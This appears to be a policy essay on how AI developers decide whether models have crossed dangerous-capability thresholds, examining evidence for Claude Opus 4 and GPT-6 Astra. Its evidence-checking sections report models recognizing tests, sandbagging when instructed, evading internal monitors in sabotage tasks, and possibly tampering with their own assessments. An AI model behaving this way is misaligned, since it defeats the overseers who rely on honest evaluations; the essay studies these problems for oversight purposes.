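These limits apply to the probability of harm, while the cost rule applies to the probability of a crossing. To compare them, multiply the probability of a crossing by the probability that a crossing leads to harm. If a model has a 2 percent chance of having crossed, and an unprotected crossed model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. That is ten times the limit for the fourth level in the IAPS example. A nuclear regulator might find a 2 percent bar lax, even though it may look extremely cautious to a software company.

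Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds because a company that has to choose an acceptable level of risk in advance cannot wait until it has estimated a model's risk and then declare that risk acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit also makes it possible to treat biology and cybersecurity consistently. But they consider present risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also warn that a strict numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate.

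Critics of the existing frameworks also want numbers to make companies' compliance easier to check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that outsiders cannot verify whether a company has followed a vague threshold, and cites precise risk thresholds as one proposed solution. A number only partly solves this, because two evaluators can agree on a 2 percent threshold and still disagree about whether a model's risk is 1 percent or 5 percent. They may also be estimating different risks, because, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out, company thresholds often leave unclear whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert.

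The objection is weaker when the decision does not depend on the exact figures. With two independent clean results and a cost ratio of 50, the developer can leave the safeguards off for any starting probability up to about 59 percent. Below about 14 percent, one clean result is enough. An expert who starts at 20 percent and one who starts at 50 percent would therefore both require two clean results.

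When experts' estimates fall on both sides of the bar, the developer should use the average, assuming it trusts the experts equally. If three experts put the probability at 0.5, 1 and 6 percent, the median is 1 percent, but the average is 2.5 percent, which is high enough to require safeguards. Using the median would ignore the one expert who sees a serious risk.

Developers can also measure some of the inputs. Kaur recommends measuring how often a test detects a dangerous ability by running it on a positive control, a reference model known to have that ability. Many laboratories build such models, but almost none report the detection rate. For a new threshold, there may be no model known to have crossed it, and it is even harder to measure how often a test flags harmless models.

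The share of models past the threshold that would still pass every test is the hardest number to measure, and it can matter most. In the example, if that share is 2 percent, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.9 percent after two clean results. If the share is 10 percent, the probability is 3.3 percent, and the developer should apply the safeguards. The decision changes when the share is about 5.6 percent, and no developer can measure it that precisely. The objection is therefore right in this case, and a developer that relies on a calculated probability just below the bar is overconfident.

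People will also disagree about how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm, which is partly a judgment of value. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly says that, in rules for deciding which AI companies need an audit, some people will tolerate more unnecessary audits and others more missed dangers. But a company's decisions imply a ratio between the two harms even if the company refuses to state one. Publishing the ratio in advance would at least let outsiders object before a particular release was at stake.

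### Will "cannot rule out" cover every model?

If developers have to prove safety, and tests can never quite prove it, every new model might end up with the status "cannot rule out". Anthropic warned in a footnote to its 2025 policy that, for a possibly substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk to its satisfaction even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. It would then choose to apply the safeguards.

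So far, not every model has received the status. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need the stronger protections. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity before it reported that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The status can also be temporary, as it was for Astra. But the worry grows as models improve, because the starting probability rises and models saturate the tests that used to separate them.

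Even then, a long series of false alarms would not show that the rule was wrong. Suppose a developer has 20 models, each with a 3 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. Safeguards on all 20 would be unnecessary for about 19 of them, an expected loss of 19.4*F*. Without safeguards, the developer would miss 0.6 crossings on average, an expected loss of 30*F*. It should protect all 20, although critics will be able to point to many false alarms.

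The objection is stronger against rules that attach one large package of safeguards to the status. A developer can instead calculate a separate bar for each safeguard. If a monitor costs a tenth of *F* and would prevent the same harm, the bar for using it is only 0.2 percent. If a pause in development costs ten times *F*, its bar is about 17 percent. A model at 3 percent would get the monitor but not the pause. The two nuclear limits work similarly. When the risk falls between them, operators must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

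A burden of proof that is too demanding may not last. Anthropic dropped its automatic rule in 2026. GovAI judged that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Separate bars would make the burden easier to maintain. Publishing an estimated range alongside the status would also help, since "cannot rule out" now applies both to a model with a 3 percent chance of having crossed and to one with a 40 percent chance.

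## Checking the evidence before relying on it

Before a developer uses a test result in such a calculation, a reviewer should check that the result is sound. Weak tools, refusals and deliberate underperformance lower a model's score, so the developer may miss that the model has crossed the threshold. Memorized answers and leaked hints raise the score and can cause a false alarm. A company that wants to rule out a capability should therefore look hardest for anything that might have lowered the score.

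### Full ability

The reviewer should first check whether the testers drew out the model's full ability. Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous hacking ability. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests hadn't shown it.

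The same article compares two testers' results on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had earlier measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why.

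Much of the difference between testers' results comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a task in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Its best speedup was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold. By that estimate, the model did about a day's expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a working week's with the experimental one.

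The number of attempts a model is allowed can also affect its score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is usually fairer, because an attacker can try again and keep whatever works. By February 2026, Anthropic was running each of its autonomy tests 30 times and reporting the best result for most of them.

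Time limits can hide an ability too. Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working browser attack, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. In a trial where people used models for help with virology procedures, those using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, while those using the older Opus 4.5 had scored 0.61. The newer model may have been less helpful, but its users may also have scored lower because they had three days instead of four.

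More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. When Anthropic raised Opus 4.6 from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, its score on a test of command-line tasks rose from 55.1 to 65.4 percent. But on a test of tool use, it scored 59.5 percent at the highest setting and 62.7 percent at the next-highest.

Helpful-only models solve the problem of refusals, but the extra training may reduce some of their abilities. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting protein function. Anthropic guards against this by testing several versions from different stages of training and using the highest score any of them achieves.

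A reviewer can often spot poor elicitation in the transcripts, where the model stops early, lacks an obvious tool or puts a correct answer in the wrong format. Another sign is a score that was still rising when the testers ran out of time or money, in which case the final score may understate what the model can do.

### Memorized answers and leaked hints

The next question is whether the test measured the intended ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

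OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws, which it could not have memorized. The new set will also become unreliable once developers train models on data from the summer of 2026.

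The other flaw that OpenAI reported was in an older biology test. The model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one of the five was ever right. OpenAI did not tell the model this, but the name of a setting in the test software revealed it. OpenAI discovered the flaw by reading transcripts in which some versions of the model from partway through training had worked out that there was only one right answer. OpenAI has now retired the test.

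That leak should have made the test easier, yet Astra scored 0.0 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If one correct pick earned full credit, random guessing would have scored about 20 percent. Astra may have scored zero because it chose several proteins at a time, or none. OpenAI did not rely on this test for its conclusion, but a reviewer should still question a surprising zero as much as a perfect score.

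The scoring can go wrong even when the questions are good. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for another cyber test could not reliably tell which flaw a model had used, so it added an AI agent to check. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after release because it had configured the tests wrongly.

Reading transcripts is the best general check for these problems. Testers can also compare a model's scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty, since a sharp drop on the new ones suggests memorization. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends asking the same question in several wordings to check that the score doesn't depend on phrasing.

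### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-designed test may mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at its maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence either way, partly because Apollo had only three days for the work.

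Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When OpenAI had Astra redo real coding jobs from its own staff in a simulated workspace, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of cases. The figure was 0.76 percent for the original jobs, which several models had done. Both figures count only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion.

A model that recognizes a test could do badly on purpose. OpenAI checked whether its monitors would catch this by instructing Astra to underperform and to hide that it was doing so. The monitors missed most of the cases, and OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." The experiment is a positive control of the kind Kaur recommends, and the monitors failed it. It shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not that it has ever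 done so unprompted.

The possibility that a model is hiding its abilities matters much more for Astra's biology results than for its cyber results. OpenAI's finding that Astra was below the Critical biology threshold depends on low scores, which a model could get by pretending not to know something. This doesn't undermine the finding that Astra had crossed the cyber threshold, because a model can't break into a browser by pretending.

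Anthropic looked for underperformance in Opus 4.6 by sampling 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, graded them for refusals and deliberate errors, and a researcher reviewed those it flagged, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it will miss a model whose underperformance leaves no trace in its reasoning. Evidence from ordinary use can supplement it, because ordinary use looks less like a test and many users are trying to get the most out of the model. But that evidence arrives only after release, so it is mainly useful for checking the previous model.

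### Shared weaknesses

Two tests count as separate evidence only if no single mistake would invalidate both. The table applies this rule to the main evidence on Astra's hacking ability.

| Evidence | Who ran it | Could Astra have memorized the answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| 20 newer V8 flaws | OpenAI | Unlikely | Far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Analyzing programs without their source code | OpenAI | Unlikely, the programs were private | 99.2% within four attempts |
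| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI's specialists | No, the flaws were unknown | Broke into both |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | Irregular | Not where the flaws were unknown | 86 of 226 |

Memorization could explain the first result but not the rest. OpenAI ran four of the five, so those four might share an error in its methods, but Irregular is a separate company with its own tests. The evidence that Astra is an exceptionally capable hacker is strong even without ExploitBench, although none of it settles what "hardened" means in OpenAI's definition.

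OpenAI's biology evidence was less varied. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, scored an early version of Astra at 57.8 percent on a virology test. OpenAI's own figure was 55.8 percent, on what is evidently the same set of questions, which SecureBio had supplied. The close match is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly. It adds nothing on whether answering virology questions makes a model dangerous. (The two figures treat refusals differently. SecureBio left them out, while OpenAI counted them as wrong.)

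The thresholds for OpenAI's three new tests at the Critical level all drew on the same expert survey. If those experts were too lenient, Astra would appear safely below the threshold on all three.

Companies also use their models to help run the tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyze the results. Anthropic warned that a model with bad intentions could tamper with its own assessment this way, but thought the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of such intentions. That reasoning is circular if any of the tests for bad intentions ran on the same software. Sonnet 4.5's grading of the transcripts has a similar weakness, since two models from one developer may miss the same problems.

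A reviewer can look for shared weaknesses by listing the questions, software, staff, graders and model version behind each result. A flaw in anything the results all share could distort every one of them, as happened in 2000 when the US television networks relied on the same Voter News Service data to call Florida.

### Staff surveys as evidence

When tests become too easy for the models, companies rely on people's opinions instead. Anthropic included a staff survey in its autonomy tests of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ran another for Opus 4.5 that November. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored above most of the cutoffs on the automated tests, and the survey became the main evidence that the model was below the threshold for AI research. At that time, a model met the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

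Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could do it already. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It said that each of the five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16.

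METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this. The most reassuring answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. If the bar for applying safeguards is 2 percent, as in the earlier example, the results could not show that the model was below it even if everyone chose that answer.

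The follow-up was also lopsided, because Anthropic went back only to the people who had given worrying answers. They may have felt some pressure to soften those answers, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never answered the question directly. METR's account is that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not say. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

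METR also doubts that staff can judge this well, because its own experiments found that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. Estimates in the survey of how much Opus 4.6 raised people's productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent, which also gives some reason for doubt. With only 16 people surveyed, even if all of them had said no at the start and Anthropic had chosen them at random, as many as 17 percent of its technical staff might have disagreed (at 95 percent confidence).

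Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Anthropic defends surveys by arguing that measuring a model's effect on real research may be more accurate than testing it on any fixed set of tasks. It was also fairly open about this survey's weakness. It published the first answers, admitted that it had set no passing mark in advance, and wrote that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the person who never answered.

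The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer next time. That seems fair. Anthropic used a survey again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, but it also published examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's researchers. Examples are better evidence than a tally of survey answers, because outsiders can judge for themselves how serious the shortcomings are.

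METR suggests letting respondents give any percentage, surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and reporting how long each person had used the model. These changes are easy to make. Anthropic could also follow up on some of the reassuring answers. If careful questioning changes those too, the first answers were unreliable in both directions.

### What companies' reports leave out

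Outsiders can make these checks only if companies publish enough detail. Stein-Perlman's main complaint in June 2025 was that companies published test results and a conclusion but rarely explained how the results supported the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but it did not explain why it thought they could not already do so. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison.

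Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. The Frontier Model Forum accepts such comparisons when the stronger model was safe without safeguards. Anthropic had not been able to say that about Opus 4, so the comparison was little evidence that Sonnet 4 was safe without them.

The companies have since addressed some of these objections. OpenAI, for example, published its indicative scores for Astra. But it still did not say what combination of results would have changed its conclusion, so readers can't tell whether the model came close to being judged dangerous.

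Researchers have proposed standard formats for such reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reporting of their chemical and biological results against one of these formats, STREAM, and urged developers to be more open where their reporting was still limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model, and that most regulations give little guidance on what to report. A standard format makes gaps easy to see, but a company can complete it and still draw the wrong conclusion, so the format must also include the reasoning behind the conclusion.

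### A minimum evidence file

Before anyone makes a threshold call, the file in front of them should contain:

- every version of the model that the testers used, including a helpful-only version, and the best score from any of them
- the tools, time, computing budget and number of attempts, with scores at several budgets to show whether they had leveled off
- the date when each test's questions became public, and results on fresh questions if the model might have seen the old ones
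- the number of refusals, and the score with refusals counted as wrong and as right
- who read the transcripts, how many they read and what they found, including any surprising zeros or perfect scores
- how often the model showed signs of recognizing a test, and whether the testers could detect underperformance when they had told the model to underperform
- a table of what the sources have in common, such as questions, software, graders and staff
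- the full wording of any survey, everyone's first answers and any later changes
- outside evaluators' findings in their own words, with their access, time and conflicts of interest
- the argument from the results to the conclusion, the results that would have reversed it, and the best case against it from someone who disagrees.

Companies will have to keep some of this evidence private, as OpenAI did with the names of the products that Astra broke into, but the people deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold should see all of it. If a gap in the file could be hiding a dangerous ability, they should not rule that ability out. They can still declare a crossing from an incomplete file if someone has checked that the model's high scores are genuine.

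## Announcing the call in stages: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can act on incomplete evidence by making a provisional call, which means applying safeguards at once and announcing that the decision may change. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. OpenAI announced a firm decision 25 days later, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one for Opus 4.

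### Claude Opus 4: protections before an answer

Until Opus 4, Anthropic had released every Claude model under its baseline protections, called ASL-2. The next set, ASL-3, was meant for models that could significantly help people who have basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. It included programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

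According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next top model would get these protections, whether or not tests had shown it needed them. In the system card, Anthropic instead presents the decision as a result of the tests. Both accounts can be true if the tests gave Anthropic no reason to change its plan. But readers can't tell what result, if any, would have led Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-2.

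The table shows the main biology results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside it.

| Test | Marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with people using only the internet | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
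| Second long virology task | Same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, each plus or minus 13 points.

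Opus 4's result was below the limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was sensible, because the trial was very imprecise. At the extremes of the two margins of error, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

The upper mark was flawed in a different way, because even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would not have reached it. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, so the ratio could not have exceeded 4. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the gap between the two groups' scores, since that gap could not exceed 0.75. With this comparison group, the trial therefore could not have shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it could fail to rule that out.

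The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one virology task and fell between the marks on the other. On the weapons questions it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's staff questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found errors that would have stopped many real attackers, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake.

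Sonnet 4's two virology scores also fell between the marks, in a zone that Anthropic said required further evaluation. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, partly because Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. The planning trial is weaker support for that conclusion than it appears in the table, because its participants used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4.

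Anthropic did rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the tests for that level, and specialists thought it unlikely to help experts much with new weapons. A company making a provisional call needs to rule out the next level too, because otherwise it might apply ASL-3 as a precaution to a model that needs stronger safeguards.

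Anthropic said that it would keep testing and might lift the protections if the results showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it did not set a date or name a test that would decide this. It also described the decision as erring on the side of caution, which its policy allowed. But the policy put the burden on Anthropic to show that the model was safe, so the company had to apply the protections once it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

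### Did Anthropic ever settle the question?

The question was still open in September 2025, when Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* again described the protections as a precaution. Anthropic had run a laboratory trial in 2024 with eight participants, some using a version of Claude and the rest using only the internet. Claude gave no detectable advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill may stop fewer novices than many experts had assumed. Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger study.

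By then it had also released an update, Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the biology section begins with tests for ruling out ASL-4 and lists the ASL-3 tests as "additional". The company had good reason to focus on ASL-4. The model already had the ASL-3 protections, so a firm answer about ASL-3 would have changed little for customers, but wrongly ruling out ASL-4 would have left the model with too few protections.

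When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. It had hoped that thresholds would give the whole industry clear points at which to act together, but conceded that important assumptions behind the policy had not worked out as expected.

The provisional wording has since become routine. Anthropic (2026) treats its autumn releases, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as having reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-1. For Haiku 5.5, a small model, it ran only automated tests and skipped the trials with people. This saves effort without weakening the protections, but "treated as" now covers models on which the evidence may be very different, since Opus 5.5 is far more likely than Opus 4 to have crossed the threshold.

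Anthropic has also begun adding protections without changing a model's status. It judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but still gave it broader safeguards that limit some biology research. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic considers well below Opus 5.5 in this area, did not get them. This approach can protect people as early as a provisional call does. But an outsider who looks only at the official status will not learn that Anthropic was worried enough to restrict the model.

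### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI moved quickly at first. On the night of August 6, 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It cited expert assessments and several days of internal tests but gave no scores. It promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model.

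Axios reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The announcement came during a run of security incidents at AI companies. It gave the public a decision to debate but no evidence they could check. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article dated August 10 on Rep. Lieu's website, discussed the announcement alongside lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

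OpenAI's August 18 update mostly described new security and monitoring. OpenAI was moving paused work on Astra into more secure systems, beginning with safety research. The update contained no new evidence about Astra's abilities, and OpenAI still said only that the model might meet the threshold.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It released the model and its system card two days later. The table shows how the published evidence grew.

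| Evidence | August 7 | September 1 | September 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Strong, no scores | 100% on known browser flaws, and far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on newer ones | More tests, including 10 of 22 targets modeled on internal systems (Sol broke into 1) |
| Hardened browser | No details | Broke in | First success after 29 hours on a less protected build, then 12 more hours for the official release |
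| Hardened operating system | No details | Gained full control from an ordinary account | Within 12 hours |
| Outside testing by Irregular | Outside tests planned | No results | 86 of 226 challenges (Sol solved 34), but no fully hardened target |

OpenAI has not said which result led it to change "cannot rule out" to "meets". The browser and operating-system attacks are the most likely reason, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, while the benchmark on which Astra got a perfect score tested known ones, some of which it may have memorized. OpenAI also did not say by which of the two routes the model reached Critical, but its summary closely matches the first, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

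Irregular's results supported OpenAI's claim of a large jump in ability. Astra completed 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, compared with 6 for Sol, and its average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much. It also found severe, previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used cloud database. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI included this result, the main published evidence against the call, in the system card, but reporters covering the call on September 1 did not have it.

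The safeguards followed the same pattern. On September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also promised to monitor Astra's written reasoning for signs of unauthorized behavior.

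Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during some sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. On September 9, OpenAI cautioned in an addition to the system card that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

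Outsiders had 27 days' notice that Astra might be dangerous, but received the full evidence only on the day of release. OpenAI could have published the system card with the call on September 1, or released the model some time after the card. Either would have given critics time to raise objections that could still affect the launch.

### Which delays the call caused

That summer, OpenAI was responding to both the Hugging Face break-in and the call on Astra. Its August 18 update discussed them together, and its September 1 announcement separated them more clearly.

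| Measure | What led to it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools | Hugging Face | Resumed case by case |
| Paused some training, including some for Astra, for two weeks | Hugging Face | Smaller-scale training resumed |
| Held back the largest planned training run | Stricter training rules, which OpenAI does not tie to one event | Restarted August 28 |
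| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | August 7 call | Much of it still paused on August 18 |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | August 7 call | Similar monitoring for customers at release |

The call clearly caused only the last two. Crediting it with the whole slowdown would overstate how much a threshold call can make a company do.

OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt for a Critical model, but while Astra's status was "cannot rule out", the company paused only the work that fell short of its new rules. By the time it declared a crossing, it had restarted its largest training run and considered the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI may have needed those weeks to collect evidence, and it did add protections from the start. But a less careful company could keep a model's status provisional until the obligations that come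 with a crossing were no longer inconvenient. The safest rule is for "cannot rule out" to trigger the same obligations as "crossed", including any halt.

### Earlier precautionary calls

OpenAI had made provisional calls before Astra. In June 2025 it described how it was preparing for models that might reach the High threshold in biology. The following month, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

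More than a year after the ChatGPT agent call, OpenAI still rated Astra High in biology only as a precaution, so OpenAI's call in biology has been provisional for almost as long as Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, eventually settled its precautionary call on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked an outside company's system, but it was only reporting an incident. An incident is evidence about a model's abilities, and the developer still has to decide whether those abilities cross the threshold.

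OpenAI could decide within weeks whether Astra had crossed the cyber threshold because its staff could safely let the model attack a real browser in a laboratory and see whether it got in. Biology testers can use only harmless substitutes for the real task, so even a high score leaves doubt about whether the model could do the task itself. A biology call may therefore stay provisional indefinitely unless the company decides beforehand which substitute results it will accept as proof.

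### What staging gains and what it costs

The main advantage of a provisional call is that protections can start sooner. If OpenAI had waited for a firm answer, work on Astra could have continued for another 25 days without the extra controls. Opus 4 might never have received ASL-3 protections if Anthropic had waited for one. A provisional call also lets a company be honest about weak evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic could not have truthfully said that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it would have been reckless to say that it had not.

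Early announcements give outsiders a specific claim to examine. The research group Epoch AI responded to the Opus 4 call by asking how Anthropic had reached it and reviewing eight AI developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release with Anthropic's earlier promises. It also noted that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, had told *TIME* that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons.

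The drawback is confusion about what the company has decided. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept its original commitment. The distinction didn't change the protections, but it could release the company from any other promise that takes effect only when a model "reaches" a level.

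A firm answer matters even when the safeguards stay the same. If Opus 4 was a false alarm, Anthropic's customers have had legitimate requests blocked needlessly. If it was a real crossing, other developers with similar models had a reason to add protections in May 2025, and a clear statement would have made that reason harder to ignore. Each unresolved call also leaves outsiders with one fewer case for judging whether the company's tests work.

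A decision desk can stop calling a race "too early to call" once officials finish counting, but an AI company has to set its own deadline. If the company has no answer by then, a good rule would keep the undecided status and the safeguards in place and require the company to publish its current estimate of the probability of a crossing, explain the delay and set a new date. With the safeguards still in place, the company would have no reason to rush to clear the model. Automatically declaring a crossing at the deadline would be worse because the declaration might be false.

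### What each announcement should state

The first announcement, when the company cannot yet rule out a crossing, should give:

- the threshold, and the part of its definition that is in doubt
- the results so far, even if only as ranges, and whether the doubt comes from high scores or from unfinished tests
- the higher thresholds that the company has ruled out, and why
- the safeguards now in force, the work now paused and any work that continues
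- the results that would lead the company to declare a crossing, and those that would clear the model
- the date of the next decision.

In an update, the company should separate new evidence about the model from news about safeguards, and say plainly if there is no new evidence. If it has paused or restarted work, it should explain why each time.

The final call should add:

- the part of the definition that the model met or failed to meet, and the result that settled it
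- the best evidence against the decision, including outside testers' reservations, in the same document
- who made the decision and whether any of the company's advisers disagreed
- known weaknesses in the safeguards
- the obligations that now begin or end
- the earliest release date, far enough ahead for outsiders to respond.

Anthropic met more of the items on the first list in May 2025 than OpenAI did on August 7, 2026, because it published scores and explained why it had ruled out ASL-4. Neither company gave a date for its next decision or said what results would settle the question.

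## Competitive pressure and who should make the call

Competition mostly pushes AI companies to declare late, or not at all, that a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. A company that declares a crossing has to add safeguards, accept delays and answer awkward questions from customers, while a rival with a similar model can say nothing and keep selling. Competition has the opposite effect on newsrooms, which are pushed to call elections early because viewers go to the channel that has already named a winner.

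### Who pays for each mistake

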